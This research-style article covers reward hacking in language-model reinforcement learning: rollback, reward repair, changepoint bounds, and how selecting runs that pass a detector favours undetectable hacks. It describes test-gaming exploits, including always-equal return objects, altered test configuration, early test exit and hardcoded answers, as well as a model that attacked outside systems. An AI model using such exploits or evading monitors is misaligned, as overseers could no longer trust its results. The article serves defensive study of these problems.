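Factories face a similar choice when an inspection finds a fault, and they commonly hold back everything made since the last clean inspection, then check the held items and release the good ones. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, suggest a statistical version that calculates a lower bound on the change point. An operator can then treat everything before that bound as unaffected, with a controlled risk of being wrong, and isolate the rest for inspection.

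The method does not require a model of the data before or after the change. For each candidate step, it tests whether the observations from that step to the alarm were equally likely to have arrived in any order. If the change came later, this stretch mixes data from before and after the change, so some orders are more likely than others and the method rejects the candidate.

The lower bound assumes that the order of the batches carries no information when the candidate start is correct. A spreading hack breaks this assumption because later batches contain more hacks than earlier ones. The method may then reject the true start and keep only later steps, so engineers would resume from a policy that had already begun to hack. The bound is more trustworthy when hacking jumps suddenly and then levels off.

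Engineers cannot keep the good updates from a suspect period and discard the rest, as a factory can with individual items, because each update started from the policy that the previous one produced. They can, however, quarantine the policy's outputs from that period. The most important to hold back are rollouts saved as training examples for another model. Khalifa and colleagues found that a small share of cheats among such examples can prime a model to hack during later reinforcement learning.

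Developers can also quarantine a whole model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the weights of a model that had attacked outside systems, and that a later review found rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model.

### Why the hack can return

If the loophole stays open, rollback mostly delays the hacking. If the log-odds of hacking grow by 0.22 per step, a policy rolled back from a hack rate of 50% to 1% returns to 50% in about 21 steps, the same number that the rollback discarded. Rolling back further, to a rate of 0.1%, adds only about ten steps.

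The square-root law, which fitted the planted-word experiments better, makes a deeper rollback more worthwhile. At the rates measured in those experiments, the climb to 50% would take 23 to 39 steps from 1% and 73 to 126 steps from 0.1%. A policy that has never produced a successful hack might also avoid finding one the second time, since chance affects whether a rare behaviour takes off, but even a deeper rollback leaves the reward for hacking in place.

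Restarts have worked better against a different problem in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that the training loss of their largest model, with 540 billion parameters, suddenly jumped about 20 times. Each time, they resumed from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss did not jump again at that point. When they started from a different checkpoint and trained on the batches that had surrounded a jump, the loss did not jump either. They concluded that a jump required a particular combination of data and model parameters, which explains why skipping the data was enough.

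A loophole in a grader yields reward whenever a policy finds it, so skipping batches would help only if a few unusual prompts had introduced the hack and the policy was unlikely to find it elsewhere. The onset of a hack is also harder to date than a jump in pretraining loss, which is visible immediately.

Anthropic's three-day rollback in February 2026 appears to be the only publicly documented case in which a developer discarded part of a large run because of reward hacking. The company also changed the training environments before resuming, so the case doesn't show what rollback alone would have achieved.

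A checkpoint with no tendency to hack may not exist. The planted word "whisper", for example, was common before training began, so no rollback within that run could have made it rare. Many current models have already been through reinforcement learning when a new run starts. Because this earlier exposure could interact with the hacking or mask it, Wu and Tang chose two models from the last generation before reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards became standard. Even these models tried to rewrite the tests within about the first ten steps. A low hack rate at the chosen checkpoint does not prove that it is safe, since Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks little at first may still discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly.

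### Switching the reward during a run

Beigi and colleagues have come closest to testing what remains after hacking stops. They took their coding model at about step 180, when 40% of its rollouts were hacks, and continued training copies of it with different rewards, without telling the model about the change. They also tracked the precursor score (the combined score from their three questions about known hacks), which was 0.74 when the copies diverged.

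In each of three copies, two of the three known exploits were closed and a different one was left open. Hacking moved to the open exploit, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks in each copy. After another 60 steps, the hack rate for the open exploit was 61% where the model could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, 54% where it could alter the test configuration, and 49% where it could end the test process early. The model's ability to explain the open exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

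Another copy was trained on the true reward, which is the score from the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and the share of fully correct solutions recovered towards 49%. But its precursor score stayed near 0.73 and ended at 0.71. The precursor score ended at 0.73 in a copy with all three exploits closed and at 0.78 in a copy that kept the original proxy.

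The score fell substantially only when the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers. Over 70 steps it dropped back towards 0.15, the level they associate with honest behaviour, while 4% to 7% of rollouts still resembled hacks. Random rewards are not a practical repair because they give the policy nothing useful to learn, but the result does show that the score was not bound to stay high under the true reward.

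In the last experiment, the researchers trained a copy on the true reward for 80 steps and then restored the flawed proxy. Sustained hacking, at a rate of 25% or more, returned in 22 steps, about seven and a half times as fast as in the original run, where it took 164 steps from the start.

That ratio probably overstates how much the earlier hacking sped up the return. The second climb started from a hack rate of 3%, while the 164 steps include a long period when the rate was lower than that. In the original run, the rate rose from 25% to 40% in 16 steps. At the same growth in log-odds, rising from 3% to 25% would have taken about 55 steps. However, the researchers describe hacking as rising over the last sixty steps of a run of roughly 200, in which case the rise from 3% to 25% may have taken only about 24 steps. Over the same range of hack rates, the return was between slightly faster and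 two and a half times as fast as the first climb.

The experiment also can't show whether the knowledge measured by the score caused the quick return. The policy still hacked 3% of the time, so the flawed proxy had hacks to reinforce immediately. Because hacking grows along an S-curve, that alone would save many steps. A useful control would be a policy with the same 3% hack rate but a low precursor score. A high score is not necessarily harmful, because a model that understands a test's gaps can also write better solutions or report the flaw.

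### Repairing the reward or going back

The results support repairing the reward and continuing training, rather than rolling back, if the repair closes every exploit. Hacking fell quickly under the true reward, and a developer who continues can keep useful skills the policy learned in other environments. But developers rarely have a true reward to train on, and a repair that misses one exploit can fail quickly. An engineer who watched only the two closed exploits would have seen hacking disappear while it spread through the third.

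Rolling back is more attractive when engineers doubt that they have found every loophole, but a short rollback might leave the precursor in place. In this run, the score was near 0.15 only before about step 104, more than 60 steps before sustained hacking. A developer at step 180 would have had to discard nearly 80 steps to reach a policy with that score.

Discarding those steps would have lost little real progress, because the pass rate on the complete tests had already peaked near step 100. Returning to that checkpoint would have restored the peak pass rate at once, while the copy trained on the true reward needed more steps to recover to a similar level. The drawback of a rollback is the useful learning it discards, which can be much less than the number of steps suggests. If the policy is also learning, without hacking, on thousands of unrelated tasks, going back 80 steps loses far more.

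Beigi and colleagues did not test rollback, because all their copies started from the same late checkpoint. A direct test would restart training from steps 60, 100, 140 and 180, with the loophole closed in some copies and open in others. It would then compare honest performance and the time until hacking returned after the researchers reopened the loophole. Until someone runs this test, it is plausible but unproven that rolling back further would remove the precursor.

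Rollback and repair can also be combined with a new prompt order. The orders that Deng and colleagues selected with their simulator delayed hacking and also raised accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, by an average of 4.7% in relative terms. The simulator also ranks prompts by how much rewarding a hack on one prompt increases hacking on others. For the top-ranked prompt, the example hack was a program that stored the answers to three inputs and returned 0 for almost everything else. Engineers could repair or postpone highly ranked prompts before restarting, although the published tests began from untrained policies, not from a checkpoint partway through a run.

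A later onset after the restart is weak evidence that a change worked, because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe. If hacking began at step 200 in the original run and the restarted run is still clean at step 240, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Restarting until no alarm sounds

Restarting until a run passes the detector can select a run whose hacking the detector missed. Suppose 80% of runs with a given recipe hack, and the detector catches 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 runs, 20 are clean and pass, and 8 hack but pass anyway, so about 29% of the passing runs hack. A developer who restarts until a run passes would need 3.6 attempts on average, and the final run would have a 29% chance of hacking regardless of the number of attempts.

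In general, if a share $p$ of runs hack, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of clean runs, then

$$P(\text{hacks} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

False alarms raise the share of passing runs that are hacking, because they remove clean runs. With an average run length of 1,000 steps, about a third of clean 400-step runs trigger a false alarm, which raises that share from 29% to 37%. If every restart begins from a checkpoint where the hack has already started to spread, 95% of runs might hack, and about two-thirds of those that pass would be hacking even with no false alarms.

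Repairing the environment helps more than an additional restart. Assuming no false alarms, if a repair reduces the share of runs that hack from 80% to 20% and the detector stays the same, 2.4% of the passing runs hack. If the detector is instead improved to catch 99% of hacking runs and the environment is not repaired, 3.8% of the passing runs hack.

The hacks that survive are also likely to be kinds the monitor misses. Suppose 72% of runs develop a hack that the monitor always catches, and another 8% develop only one that it can't recognise. The calculation is unchanged, but now the monitor can't detect any of the hacks in passing runs, even if it is run again. Selecting one run out of three or four puts much less pressure on the policy than training directly against the monitor, but it favours undetectable hacks in the same way. Engineers should therefore record how many restarts preceded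 the run they keep, and review its rollouts with a check that wasn't used to stop the other runs.
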